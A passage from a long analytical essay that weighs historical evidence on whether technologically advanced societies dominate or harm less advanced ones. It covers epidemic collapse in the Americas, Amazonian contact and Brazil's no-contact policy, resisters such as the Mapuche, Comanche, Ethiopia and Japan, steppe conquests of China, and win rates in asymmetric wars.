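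DNA offers a check that does not rely on colonial documents. Geneticists can use it to estimate a group's effective population size, roughly the number of breeding adults needed to account for the genetic variety among its descendants. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* found that effective size had fallen by an average of 90 per cent over the last 20 generations. The fall was 59 per cent on the Pacific coast of South America and over 99 per cent among some Mexican peoples. Effective size does not measure total population, so the close match with Koch's figure may be partly chance. Still, an average fall of 90 per cent is hard to reconcile with the lowest published estimates of the population loss, which are 40 per cent or less.

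### What a new disease does to a population

In a large city, measles never goes away. Children catch it, and most survive and are immune as adults. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) explains that the statistician Maurice Bartlett studied measles in 19 English and Welsh towns in the 1950s and found that it needs a population of about 250,000 to persist in this way. In a very small population, the virus infects nearly everyone, runs out of people to infect and disappears. If it stays away for a lifetime, everyone who was immune has died by the time it returns, and the community is as vulnerable as it was the first time. Researchers call an outbreak among people without earlier exposure a virgin soil epidemic.

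Such an epidemic makes adults and children ill at the same time, so few people are well enough to fetch water, nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. Some people who would have survived the infection then die of thirst, hunger or neglect. Europeans could suffer in the same way. Iceland had too few people to keep smallpox in circulation, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of the island's 50,000 inhabitants in a year, according to *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003).

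The Americas lost a much larger share of their population than Iceland because many diseases arrived, one after another. Koch and colleagues list at least eight major ones, including smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus. If eight such diseases had each killed 30 per cent of the people then alive, with no recovery in between, about 6 per cent of the population (0.7⁸) would have been left. The Black Death, a single disease, killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europeans.

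Popular accounts often attribute the deaths to indigenous Americans having "no immunity". Jones, a historian of medicine, objects that this can mean several things. They might have lacked protective genes or antibodies from childhood infections, or been too hungry and exhausted to fight off disease. The evidence for a genetic weakness is thin. People in isolated Amazonian groups have shown normal immune responses to measles and several vaccines. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, which gave natural selection little time to make Europeans resistant. The lack of childhood exposure is better established, but it matters only for some diseases, since many common infections leave little lasting immunity in anyone.

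### War, slavery and hunger

*Beyond Germs* (UBC Press, 2016), a collection of essays edited by Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, challenges the idea that germs did nearly all the damage. According to the publisher's description, the contributors accept that European diseases were devastating but think other scholars have exaggerated their effect. In their view, war, enslavement and the seizure of land helped to cause epidemics, made them deadlier and then kept populations from recovering.

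Kelton's work on what is now the south-eastern United States gives an example of how this could happen. English traders in Carolina bought captives as slaves, so native groups raided one another for people to sell. Villagers crowded together behind fortifications for safety and ran short of food. Commonplace's *Contemplating Contagion* recounts that smallpox broke out in Virginia in 1696 and followed the trade routes as far as the Gulf Coast and the Mississippi Valley. The virus would have been dangerous anyway, but the slave trade helped it spread and made villagers more vulnerable to it. In his chapter on the Cherokee, Kelton also argues that violence and war reduced their numbers more than smallpox did.

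Jones gives several cases in which similar peoples met the same diseases but suffered different losses, which suggests that germs alone do not explain how many people died. Hawaiians suffered more than Samoans, which the researcher Stephen Kunitz attributed to differences in how Europeans seized their land. The Navajo population grew steadily after Europeans arrived. In Peru, the district of Huamanga lost only about 20 per cent of its people between 1532 and 1570, while parts of the coast lost about 98 per cent. The Peruvian contrast is weaker evidence about colonial treatment than the other cases, because Huamanga's altitude also protected it from some diseases.

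Europeans who had grown up with these diseases could die in huge numbers too when conditions were bad enough. About 80 per cent of the colonists at Jamestown in Virginia died between 1607 and 1625, amid hunger, illness and despair.

Even so, Jones gives infectious disease the dominant role in the overall collapse, because witnesses from Quebec to Peru described terrible epidemics, including some that isolated missionaries or traders carried to otherwise intact communities. He does not think anyone can work out exactly how much each cause contributed, partly because the causes multiply each other's effects. If an epidemic would kill 30 per cent of a well-fed village and 50 per cent of a starving one, disease and hunger together cause the extra deaths.

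Jones points out that a population shrinking by only 2.3 per cent a year loses 90 per cent of its people in a century. That could happen without any spectacular epidemic, if deaths exceeded births year after year. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* quotes figures for both slow and fast declines. The Munduruku lost 93 per cent of their population in 81 years, or about 3 per cent a year, while the Nambikwara lost 90 per cent in eight years, or about 25 per cent a year.

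### Contact in the Amazon since 1875

Some Amazonian peoples had their first sustained contact with outsiders only in the twentieth century, when officials, missionaries and anthropologists could record what happened. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, used censuses of 238 indigenous societies in Brazil. For 22 societies, they had population estimates from an average of 45 years before peaceful contact. These earlier populations were on average 5.5 times as large as those at contact, so most of the loss came before the date counted as contact. Diseases can spread between neighbouring groups, and many groups had already suffered violence from settlers.

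After contact, 24 societies lost a further 43 per cent of their people on average and reached their lowest point about nine years later. If both averages applied to one society, about a tenth of its people would have remained, which is close to Koch's figure for the whole hemisphere.

Most of the surviving societies then recovered quickly. About 85 per cent of them grew overall after contact, typically by 3 to 4 per cent a year. Epidemics had killed mainly infants and old people, so many survivors were of an age to have children. Some of the growth also came from groups merging. But the sample leaves out the societies that did not survive. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of Brazil's indigenous societies died out after colonisation began.

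These growth rates support the argument in *Beyond Germs* that something kept earlier populations from recovering. A population that loses 30 per cent of its people and then grows by 3 per cent a year returns to its old size in about 12 years. Yet the population of central Mexico kept falling until about 1650, more than a century after the first smallpox epidemic. Either new epidemics came too quickly for people to recover, or colonial rule raised deaths and lowered births between epidemics, and probably both happened.

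Walker and colleagues compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008, which together killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three-quarters of them. The typical epidemic struck a society of 180 people and killed 32 of them within a year, but death rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

Death rates fell over the century and with time since contact. The fitted curve starts at 26 per cent a year at contact and halves about every 19 years. It explains only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one group. The data include only four epidemics after 2000, all with death rates under 5 per cent, and two of those were hepatitis, which kills few people anyway.

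Hill saw several first contacts and concluded that round-the-clock medical care and food could bring deaths close to zero. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists treated pneumonia with antibiotics and fed the sick, and only one person died. Among the Yora in Peru, missionaries gave good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks. This evidence comes from one researcher's recollections of small groups, but genes do not easily explain the Yora deaths, because the Yora had the same genes before the missionaries left.

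Priscilla Oliveira, an anthropologist with the campaign group Survival International, gives a very different account in Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* She says that half of a people commonly died in the first year after contact, even when expeditions took doctors and medicine. Both accounts can be true if those expeditions did not stay long enough. Hill thinks a team has to commit to staying for years or even decades, which few governments have been willing to fund.

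### The policy of leaving people alone

For much of the twentieth century, Brazil sent expeditions to make contact with isolated peoples. Its indigenous affairs agency, Funai, ended the practice in 1987, largely because of the deaths that followed contact. Sydney Possuelo, an official who helped bring about the change, had taken part in contacts with seven peoples and had seen disease and loss of land follow every time. Funai now watches isolated groups from a distance and tries to keep intruders out. It has 114 records of such groups but has confirmed only 29.

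Since the 1960s, India has banned visits to North Sentinel Island, the Centauri Dreams reader's example. The ban protects both the islanders and would-be visitors, according to Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados*.

In 2015 two American anthropologists criticised the policy in the journal *Science*, arguing that governments should make controlled contact with all isolated peoples. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* supports part of their case, arguing that well-staffed contact need not be devastating and that a group that keeps at least 30 to 50 members has a reasonable chance of survival. Accidental contacts have the worst outcomes, so the choice of policy depends on whether a government can keep outsiders away.

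Brazil faced that problem on 16 November 2026, when between 15 and 20 isolated Awá people approached a village of the Guajajara, another indigenous people, in the Arariboia reserve in Maranhão state. The Guajajara gave them yams, and the Awá went back into the forest. Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia* (2026) reported that people saw them near villages again the next morning.

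Villagers thought the children and old people looked very thin, but no medical team has confirmed malnutrition. The minister for indigenous peoples, Eloy Terena, said the approach might be a call for help from people hemmed in by loggers and miners, and told officials not to force contact (*Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados*, dnoticias.pt, 2026). The authorities closed the reserve to outsiders at the request of local chiefs and residents to reduce the risk of infection (*Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez*, Diario de Pernambuco, 2026).

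Brazil could easily overpower any of these groups, so its policy is a clear exception to the conduct claim. But it adopted the policy after most of its indigenous societies had already died out, and not everyone in the country follows it. Funai confirmed in 1999 that the isolated Kawahiva people existed but did not begin marking the boundary of their land until 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos*. Loggers and land-grabbers threatened them throughout those years. Applications for mining permits surround 80 per cent of the 55 isolated groups whose existence Funai has confirmed or is studying, as O Povo reported in *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025).

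### Harm without intent

The Zo'é of northern Brazil show how contact can be disastrous even when nobody intends conquest. Between 1982 and 1987, missionaries approached them with gifts such as tools. According to Superinteressante, a quarter of the Zo'é died of common illnesses such as influenza, and the missionaries themselves asked Funai for help. The mission disputes this account.

Deaths from disease support the claim that contact harms less advanced societies, but they are not evidence of how advanced societies choose to behave. Deaths from forced labour, slave raids and the loss of farmland are evidence of both the harm and the conduct. The 90 per cent loss in the Americas includes both kinds of death, and disease and mistreatment often contributed to the same death, so the whole figure should not be cited as proof of deliberate conduct. Disease can also help newcomers who do want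 to conquer, as when smallpox weakened Tenochtitlan before the siege, so some of what looks like military superiority may be the chance effect of disease.

An epidemic after contact requires two populations that the same germs can infect but that have had separate histories of disease. It does not depend on which side has better technology. Technology contributes indirectly, because ships carry infected people. Many of these diseases also came from farm animals and spread best in dense settlements, both of which helped Eurasian societies develop their technology. The link is loose, though, since Tenochtitlan was a large city whose people kept few kinds of domestic animal. Modern technology can even protect the less advanced side, as it did when antibiotics from outside saved most of the Northern Ache.

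In tropical Africa, the newcomers were more vulnerable to disease than the local population. Many Africans had some protection against malaria, either from surviving it in childhood or from inherited traits such as the sickle-cell gene. Europeans arriving on the West African coast had neither and died in large numbers, which helped delay their conquest of the interior despite their ships and guns.

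## Cases where the less advanced side held out, caught up or won

Malaria was one of several obstacles that stopped better-equipped newcomers from taking control. Some newcomers could not keep themselves alive and supplied. Others faced opponents who learned to fight back or conquered them, or had too small an advantage to take more than a few ports. These cases can refute the claim that the more advanced side always dominates, but historians remember them because they are exceptions, so we can't use them to estimate how often that side fails.

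### Newcomers who could not sustain themselves

Norse sailors from Greenland reached North America almost five centuries before Columbus. *Evidence for European presence in the Americas in ad 1021* (Kuitems, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) dates Norse activity at L'Anse aux Meadows, in northern Newfoundland, to that year. A burst of cosmic radiation in 993 caused a sudden rise in radioactive carbon in tree rings all over the world. The team found that rise in three pieces of wood cut with metal tools. They then counted the rings from there to the bark, which showed that all three pieces came from trees cut in 1021.

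The Norse who reached Vinland had iron weapons and ocean-going ships, and the people they met there had neither. *Eirik the Red's Saga* describes how relations broke down, but Icelanders wrote it down about two centuries later, so its details are uncertain. In the extract in *Aboriginal Peoples Encountered in Vinland*, on the history website Canadian Mysteries, the two sides at first traded furs for strips of red cloth, and the Norse leaders forbade their men to sell swords or spears. Some weeks later a large local force arrived in boats and attacked. The Norse lost two men and killed many more, but decided they would never be safe there and prepared to go home.

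The archaeologist Birgitta Wallace gives more practical reasons in Canadian Mysteries' *L'Anse aux Meadows and Vinland*. The Greenland colony began with only 400 to 500 people, and about a tenth of them were needed to run the Newfoundland base. The hardwood, grapes and nuts they wanted grew some 3,800 kilometres from home. Norway was closer and could also supply metals, flour and much else. The inhabitants outnumbered the Norse, and Wallace thinks Norse weapons were only slightly better than theirs.

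Later European colonies survived much worse losses because they had better supply lines. Archaeologist Thomas McGovern notes in Canadian Mysteries' *Norse Vinland and Later European Colonies* that more than 6,000 people had died at Jamestown by early 1627, probably more than ever lived in Norse Greenland at one time. Ships from England kept bringing replacements, while Greenland had few ships and nobody to spare.

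Archaeologists disagree about how long the Norse used L'Anse aux Meadows. Canadian Mysteries' *Why Did They Leave?* puts the occupation at less than a decade, because the Norse left little rubbish and no graves, and took their tools with them. *New horizons at L'Anse aux Meadows* (Ledger, Girdland-Flink and Forbes, 2019) suggests that the Norse may have used the site for a century. A few short stays spread over several decades would fit both findings.

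The Norse failure in Vinland, their name for the region, counts against the capability claim. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because the Norse may not have wanted the land very much. Wallace told Live Science, in *Why didn't the Vikings colonize North America?*, that they were not interested in colonising it at the time. The inhabitants kept their independence, and Europeans did not return in strength until after John Cabot's voyage of 1497.

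Europeans in tropical Africa had far more people and money behind them than the Norse did, and they wanted what the continent had. The Portuguese began trading along the West African coast in the 1440s. But apart from some footholds, such as Portuguese Angola and the Dutch colony at the Cape, Europeans controlled little of the interior south of the Sahara until the late nineteenth century. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (2010), the historian Daniel Headrick calls it an anomaly that the Portuguese did not repeat in Africa what the Spaniards had done in the Americas. He thinks disease explains it.

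*The White Man's Grave* (Curtin, 1961) reports that between 30 and 70 per cent of European newcomers to the West African coast in the late eighteenth century died in their first year. Survivors then died at a rate of 8 to 12 per cent a year. In April 1792, 269 British settlers left for Bulama Island, off what is now Guinea-Bissau, and by November 1793 all but nine had died or deserted. Doctors made matters worse over the next few decades. In the 1780s British doctors had relied heavily on cinchona bark, the one treatment that worked against malaria, but by the 1820s they had largely given it up, partly because it did nothing for yellow fever and they could not reliably tell the two diseases apart. Instead they drained large amounts of blood from fever patients and dosed them with mercury.

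Death rates among Europeans fell across three British steamer expeditions up the Niger. A private expedition in 1832–34 lost 83 per cent of its Europeans. The government's expedition of 1841–42 carried chemical filters to clean the air, but these did not keep out mosquitoes, and 35 per cent of its Europeans died. One of its surgeons, T. R. H. Thomson, then tested quinine, the drug made from cinchona bark, on himself. He found that he needed a larger daily dose than doctors had been giving, and he stayed free of fever until he returned to England and stopped taking it. In 1854 the members of a third expedition took quinine regularly and nobody died, although its commander, William Baikie, at first gave more credit to his choice of season.

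Europeans needed more than quinine to conquer a continent. Headrick adds steam gunboats, which could go up rivers that sailing ships could not enter, and better guns. As late as the 1830s the British Army used a musket much like the one it had carried in 1704, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick. Soldiers then got breech-loading rifles, which they loaded quickly from the rear, and later the Maxim machine gun. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army of about 25,000 killed some 10,000 of its opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. By one estimate Headrick cites, Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914.

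*Malaria and French Imperialism* (Cohen, 1983) disputes the importance of quinine. The French used surprisingly little of it even into the twentieth century and went on dying of malaria, yet their African empire grew steadily. They relied more and more on African soldiers, recruiting them in one conquered territory to take the next. Death rates among Europeans fell because fewer Europeans were fighting and because living conditions improved after the conquest. In Algeria, for example, the annual death rate fell from 77 per thousand in 1837–47 to 11 per thousand in 1892. *Science on the Niger* also uses the 1841 expedition to challenge accounts in which technology decides the outcome, but the technology that failed in 1841 was the air filter, so that failure is not evidence against quinine.

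Cohen's point is harder to answer. If he is right, the French overcame malaria largely by recruiting local people, as Cortés did to make up for his lack of numbers, and medicine was only one way of dealing with the disease. Either way, malaria delayed the conquest of the African interior by about four centuries but did not prevent it.

The delay also did not protect Africans from harm. While Europeans held little more than trading posts on the coast, their traders bought about 12.5 million captives, mostly from African rulers and merchants, and shipped them across the Atlantic. This history is evidence against the capability claim, but it is also some of the best evidence for the harm claim.

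### Opponents who adapted

The Mapuche of southern Chile lived in scattered farming communities and had no horses, guns or iron when the Spaniards arrived. The invasion began much as it had in Peru. At Quilacura in 1546, Pedro de Valdivia's 60 soldiers and their indigenous auxiliaries beat 1,500 to 2,000 warriors, by modern estimates. But the Spaniards had captured a boy named Lautaro, who became Valdivia's servant and worked in his stables. Lautaro escaped and taught his people how to fight men on horseback. On 25 December 1553, at Tucapel, the Mapuche killed Valdivia and every Spaniard with him.

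The Mapuche lost many later battles, and Lautaro died in 1557, but they kept learning. By 1558 some of them carried firearms, and by the end of the century they had large herds of horses and fought as cavalry. In December 1598 about 600 Mapuche ambushed the governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who as a young officer had captured Túpac Amaru in Peru. They killed him and all but two of the 50 Spaniards with him. Over the next six years the Mapuche drove the Spaniards out of seven towns south of the Bío Bío river.

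Spain then paid for a permanent army on the frontier, but from the 1640s it increasingly negotiated. After an uprising in 1723, the two sides agreed to hold three or four trade fairs a year. The Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to seize, so a victory over one community did not bind the rest. They kept most of their land until the Chilean army occupied it between 1861 and 1883, nearly three centuries after the ambush. But epidemics killed many of them, and the Spanish crown allowed colonists to enslave Mapuche captives for much of the seventeenth century.

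The Comanche gained even more from Spanish horses. They moved onto the plains of what is now Texas in the early 1700s, pushed out the Apache, and bought guns from French and later American traders. The historian Pekka Hämäläinen argues in *The Comanche Empire* (2008) that they became the leading power in the region and that Spanish colonists had to adapt to them. In 1758 about 2,000 Comanche and allied warriors destroyed the mission at San Sabá. Spanish officials made peace in the 1780s and kept it with regular gifts. In the 1830s and 1840s, Comanche raiders rode hundreds of miles into Mexico to take horses and captives.

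Hämäläinen's use of "empire" is debatable, since the Comanche had no central government and did not try to rule the towns they raided, but there is little doubt that those towns feared them. Headrick, too, treats the grasslands of both Americas as places where European conquest stalled.

The Comanche remained powerful for about 150 years. They numbered perhaps 40,000 in the late 1770s, before smallpox sharply cut their population. Later, drought and hunting reduced the bison herds they lived on. In September 1874 American cavalry surprised a large camp in Palo Duro Canyon. The soldiers killed few people but shot more than a thousand horses. The last independent bands surrendered in 1875, when fewer than 2,000 Comanche were left.

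Ethiopia adapted mainly by buying weapons. Headrick argued in a 1979 article that Europeans were careful to keep their new guns from Africans and Asians, but they also competed with one another and wanted to make money. Emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles and artillery from French and Russian suppliers, and even from Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, he brought roughly 100,000 men, most with firearms, against about 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops under General Oreste Baratieri. Baratieri's columns lost touch with one another in the mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately, killing some 6,000 men. Italy recognised Ethiopian independence that October, though it kept its colony in Eritrea.

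The victory at Adwa kept Ethiopia independent for forty years, but Menelik's successors could not match Italy's aircraft as he had matched its rifles. Headrick describes aviation as a new technology that restored an advantage Western powers were losing on the ground. Italy invaded again in October 1935 with bombers and mustard gas and took the capital in May 1936. Ethiopians kept resisting, and with British help they drove the Italians out in 1941, after five years of occupation.

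Japan came into contact with Europeans in 1543, when Portuguese traders landed with matchlock guns. Japanese smiths were soon making their own, and in 1592 Japan sent about 158,000 soldiers to invade Korea. Portugal and Spain had no force in Asia that could threaten such an army. Japan's rulers came to fear that Christian missionaries would turn their subjects against them, so they expelled the Spanish in 1624 and the Portuguese in 1639. When a Portuguese embassy came in 1640 to ask to resume trade, the Japanese executed 61 of its members. They confined the Dutch to a small island at Nagasaki and kept all other Europeans out for more than two centuries.

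By the 1850s Japan had fallen far behind the West in technology. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers, and Japan could not force him to leave. By 1858 Western powers had obtained treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. The treaties gave these powers partial control over Japan, and they seemed likely to gain more. But in 1868 rebels overthrew the government in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new leaders introduced conscription, sent students abroad and hired foreign engineers and officers. Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899 and control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had defeated China and Russia and annexed Korea.

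Of these four countries and peoples, only Japan caught up permanently. The other three show that a technology gap at contact can be a poor guide to the next few centuries, which weakens any capability claim that relies on that gap. The four cases do little to weaken the conduct claim, because Spain, Italy and the United States kept fighting or came back later, and Japan used its new advantage against its neighbours.

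### Steppe conquests of China

Hawking and Tyson assumed that the richer and more learned society would be the conqueror. In China it was twice the other way round.

Around 1200, two states divided most of China, the Jin in the north and the Song in the south. Together they had more than 100 million people, with printed books, paper money and gunpowder bombs, and the Song also had a large navy. The Mongols numbered perhaps a million herders and had only just adopted a script from their Uyghur neighbours. Genghis Khan united them in 1206 and attacked the Jin in 1211. His successors conquered the Jin in 1234 and began a war with the Song the next year. They took the Song capital in 1276 and destroyed the last Song fleet in 1279.

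The Manchus, who conquered China in the 17th century, came from the forests and farmland to its north-east. They had taken up farming and town life long before the conquest, so they were not nomads, but they were far fewer and poorer than the Ming dynasty's subjects, who numbered well over 100 million. The Manchu leader Nurhaci went to war with the Ming in 1618. In 1644 Chinese rebels captured Beijing and the Ming emperor hanged himself. A Ming general, Wu Sangui, then let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight the rebels. The Manchus took Beijing within weeks and spent the next four decades subduing the rest of the country.

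It is circular to say that the conquerors were ahead in the technology that mattered, cavalry warfare, if that technology is picked after seeing who won. A Mongol horseman had several mounts and a powerful composite bow, and he had ridden and hunted since childhood. Headrick would count all this as technology, since his definition covers domesticated animals and the skills needed to use them, including "riding a horse, but not running".

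Song territory had little good pasture, and from 1074, long before the Mongol invasion, the government ran an agency that traded Sichuan tea for horses from the Tibetan borderlands. Officials would not have done this if they had thought their own horses good enough. We can therefore say, without looking at the result of the war, that the Song were behind in cavalry and well ahead in shipbuilding, siege engines and gunpowder.

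But the Mongols could not defeat the Song with cavalry alone. The Song fortress of Xiangyang blocked the way south and held out for about five years, until 1273. The Mongols took it with river warships built with the help of a Song defector, and giant stone-throwing machines designed by engineers from Persia. The Manchus also relied on outsiders for cannon. At Ningyuan in 1626, Ming defenders drove off the Manchu leader Nurhaci with guns of European design. Within about five years his successor had Chinese smiths casting copies, and in 1633 two rebel Ming commanders brought him an artillery force with trained gunners.

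The Mongols and Manchus were less advanced across a broad range of technologies, but they began with an advantage in cavalry warfare. They recruited Chinese and Persian specialists to make up for what they lacked in other kinds of war. If "more advanced" means having more wealth, higher literacy and the widest range of tools, these conquests seriously weaken the capability claim. They are still consistent with a narrower claim about weapons that suit the terrain, but that claim is much less useful for prediction.

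The Mongols ruled the whole of China until 1368, and the Manchu Qing dynasty lasted until 1912. These conquests are weaker evidence of what happens at first contact, since the Chinese had traded with steppe peoples and fought them for more than a thousand years. The conquered side suffered terribly. Officials in the two Chinese states had registered more than 100 million people around 1200, while the Mongol government counted about 59 million in 1290, although some of the missing people had probably avoided registration.

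### Small gaps and partial control in Asia

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, and within twenty years the Portuguese had defeated a large Muslim fleet off Diu and seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz. They made merchants buy passes to sail the Indian Ocean. They held little land beyond the ports, and they sometimes lost at sea. Chinese coastal forces beat them in 1521 and 1522. A Persian army with English ships took Hormuz in 1622, and Omani Arabs drove the Portuguese from Muscat in 1650 and Mombasa in 1698.

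The English East India Company, a trading company chartered in 1600, went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, and had to apologise and pay a fine. Seventy years later it conquered Bengal, and by the mid-nineteenth century it controlled nearly all of India directly or through dependent princes.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, uses cases like these to make a general argument against the military revolution thesis. Kinkel (2019), in her review of the book, explains the thesis as the idea that between 1450 and 1750 guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to raise larger, better-trained armies and build bureaucracies to manage them. On this view, constant war at home gave Europeans an advantage abroad, which is also roughly how the economic historian Philip Hoffman explains their success.

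In *Empires of the Weak*, quoted in a review by Yazdani (2021), Sharman replies that massed musketeers behind pikemen dominated European battlefields but were almost absent elsewhere. Europeans expanded overseas with "tiny expeditionary forces". Their Asian opponents also had gunpowder, and the Chinese and Ottomans had pioneered some of the methods Europeans later used. A side that fell behind usually caught up quickly.

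Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century, so he explains their expansion in other ways. The publisher's summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* gives three reasons. European diseases devastated the Americas. In Asia and Africa, Europeans deferred to strong local rulers and traded with their permission. They became dominant at sea largely by default, because the great Asian powers cared about land and were mostly indifferent to maritime trade and war. Sharman also compares Europe with its contemporaries. Gordon writes in his review, *Empires of the Weak*, that the Qing, Mughal and Ottoman land empires lasted for centuries, while the European maritime empires, at least as projects run by states, lasted for decades.

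The argument is least convincing about the sea. Some Asian powers were indifferent to it, but others tried to control it and failed. The fleet that the Portuguese defeated off Diu in 1509 belonged mainly to Egypt and Gujarat, and it had gone there to fight them. Headrick also describes stiff resistance from the Ottomans, Chinese and Gulf Arabs in coastal waters.

Yazdani agrees that Asia's large empires were not militarily behind for most of this period, but he thinks Sharman goes too far in denying that Europeans had any lasting advantage. His main example is India. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 Company troops faced an army of about 50,000 under the nawab, the ruler of Bengal. Much of that army stood still because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had made a secret deal with the Company. Yazdani lists bribery among the causes of the conquest, alongside better British gunfire, Mughal decline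 and loans from Indian bankers. Bengal's taxes then gave the Company more revenue than any other power in India had.

The Company spent much of that money on Indian soldiers. It also had the Royal Navy's support against Mysore, the southern kingdom that resisted it longest, under Haidar Ali and Tipu Sultan. Both rulers tried to build a fleet but could not match the British one, which Yazdani considers a key reason for their defeat. The Company killed Tipu and took his capital in 1799. Yazdani sees finance and sea power as structural advantages, even when the two sides' muskets were much alike.

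Headrick takes a position between them. He attributes the British conquest of India to tactics and organisation rather than weapons. He also thinks this kind of advantage had reached its limits by the early nineteenth century, when the British met disaster in Afghanistan and the French suffered enormous losses in taking Algeria.

If Sharman is right that Europeans and Asians had roughly equal technology, the modest Portuguese gains are not an exception to the rule that advanced societies dominate less advanced ones, because the rule is about unequal societies. For the same reason, the conquest of India does not support the rule. It shows that a foreign company can take over a subcontinent without much better weapons, which weakens the idea that the technology gap decides these encounters. The conquest is still not reassuring about how powerful outsiders behave, as the Company used each new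 source of power to acquire more territory. Indian resistance delayed the Company for decades in places but ended in conquest everywhere except in a few border states.

Sharman also says that "Europeans didn't win in the end", because their empires collapsed and insurgents have often beaten Western armies since. Yazdani objects that a modern power's defeats reflect political decisions about how much force to use. The United States has weapons that could destroy any country, so losing a war does not prove that it lacked the capability to win.

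### What the exceptions share

The dates matter as much as the outcomes, because many of these peoples kept their independence for longer than most modern states have existed.

| Case | Outcome | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinland | Independence kept | 1021 until after 1497 | Later European settlement |
| African interior | Independence kept in most places | 1440s to 1880s | New medicine, steamers and guns, and African recruits |
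| Mapuche | Independence kept | 1598 to 1883 | Chilean army |
| Comanche | Independence kept | Early 1700s to 1875 | American army and loss of the bison |
| Ethiopia | Independence kept | 1896 to 1936, and again from 1941 | Italian invasion |
| Japan | Independence kept, then partial control | 1543 to 1850s, then until 1911 | Western warships, then Japan's own reforms |
| China and the Mongols | Conquest by the less advanced side, on a broad list of technologies | 1279 to 1368 | Chinese revolt |
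| China and the Manchus | Conquest by the less advanced side, on the same list | 1644 to 1912 | Revolution |
| Portuguese in the Indian Ocean | Partial control | From about 1510, much reduced by 1700 | Asian and European rivals |
| East India Company in India | Conquest | From 1757, under the British Crown from 1858 to 1947 | Indian independence |

These societies did not share a form of government. Having no ruler to capture helped the Mapuche and the Comanche, but Japan and Ethiopia held out partly because a central government could raise a large army or carry out reforms. They also responded in different ways. Sharman argues that non-Western powers that used irregular tactics gave Europeans more trouble, and that those that copied Western armies often made themselves easier to conquer. The Mapuche and Comanche fit this well. Egypt, which Headrick names as a failed imitator, fits it too,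 but Japan does not. Imitation takes decades, and Japan had that time because no Western power tried to conquer it in the 1860s.

The successful resisters all had enough people and enough time. Their societies survived the first encounter intact, unlike those of the Taíno and the Moriori. Most Africans and Asians had already lived with the diseases that Europeans carried. The Mapuche and Comanche had not, and they suffered badly, but enough of them survived to keep fighting. Distance, malaria, mountains or open grassland made each attempt at conquest difficult for the newcomers. In time, the resisters could steal, buy or learn to make the technology that had frightened them at first, and horses taken from the Spanish were just as useful to their new owners.

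This way of catching up depends on tools that people can copy. The Mapuche could breed horses and the Ethiopians could buy rifles, but neither could build the factories that supplied their enemies. When those factories produced something new, the gap opened again. Between the 1870s and the early 1900s, the Mapuche, the Comanche and most of the peoples of the African interior lost their independence to opponents with industrial weapons and transport. Japan kept its independence because it also built the factories.

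## Win rates in wars between strong and weak opponents

To find out how often the weaker side wins, we need a list of wars compiled by a fixed rule. The best-known list comes from *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. He went through the Correlates of War, a standard database of conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and kept the asymmetric wars, in which one side had far greater material power than the other.

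To measure power, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and required the result to be at least five times the weaker side's, or ten times before halving. In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million and 256,000. The ratio after halving is about 50 to 1.

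The threshold is lower than it sounds because the formula multiplies population by number of soldiers. A country passes it with a little over three times its opponent's population and a little over three times its opponent's soldiers.

The weak side won nearly 30 per cent of the wars on the list. In a 2005 book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars from 1800 to 2003 and put the weak side's share at 28.5 per cent. The strong side won less often in each half-century than in the one before:

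| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 30 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 28 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 21 | 48.8% |

A summary on Nieman Watchdog differs slightly from the article. It puts the weak side's win rate at "nearly 29 percent" and describes tenfold power as the strong side's average advantage, but in the article tenfold is the minimum.

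Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so the weak side's "victories" include wars that nobody won, such as Korea. There are also so few wars since 1950 that recoding four of them would move the last figure in the table by nine percentage points.

The list also leaves out every society that submitted without a war, or was too small to fight one on this scale. The Moriori are missing for both reasons. Strong states therefore probably got their way more often in the nineteenth century than their win rate suggests. The list also omits states that could have attacked a weaker neighbour but never did, so it can't show how often strong states use their power.

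### Size and technology

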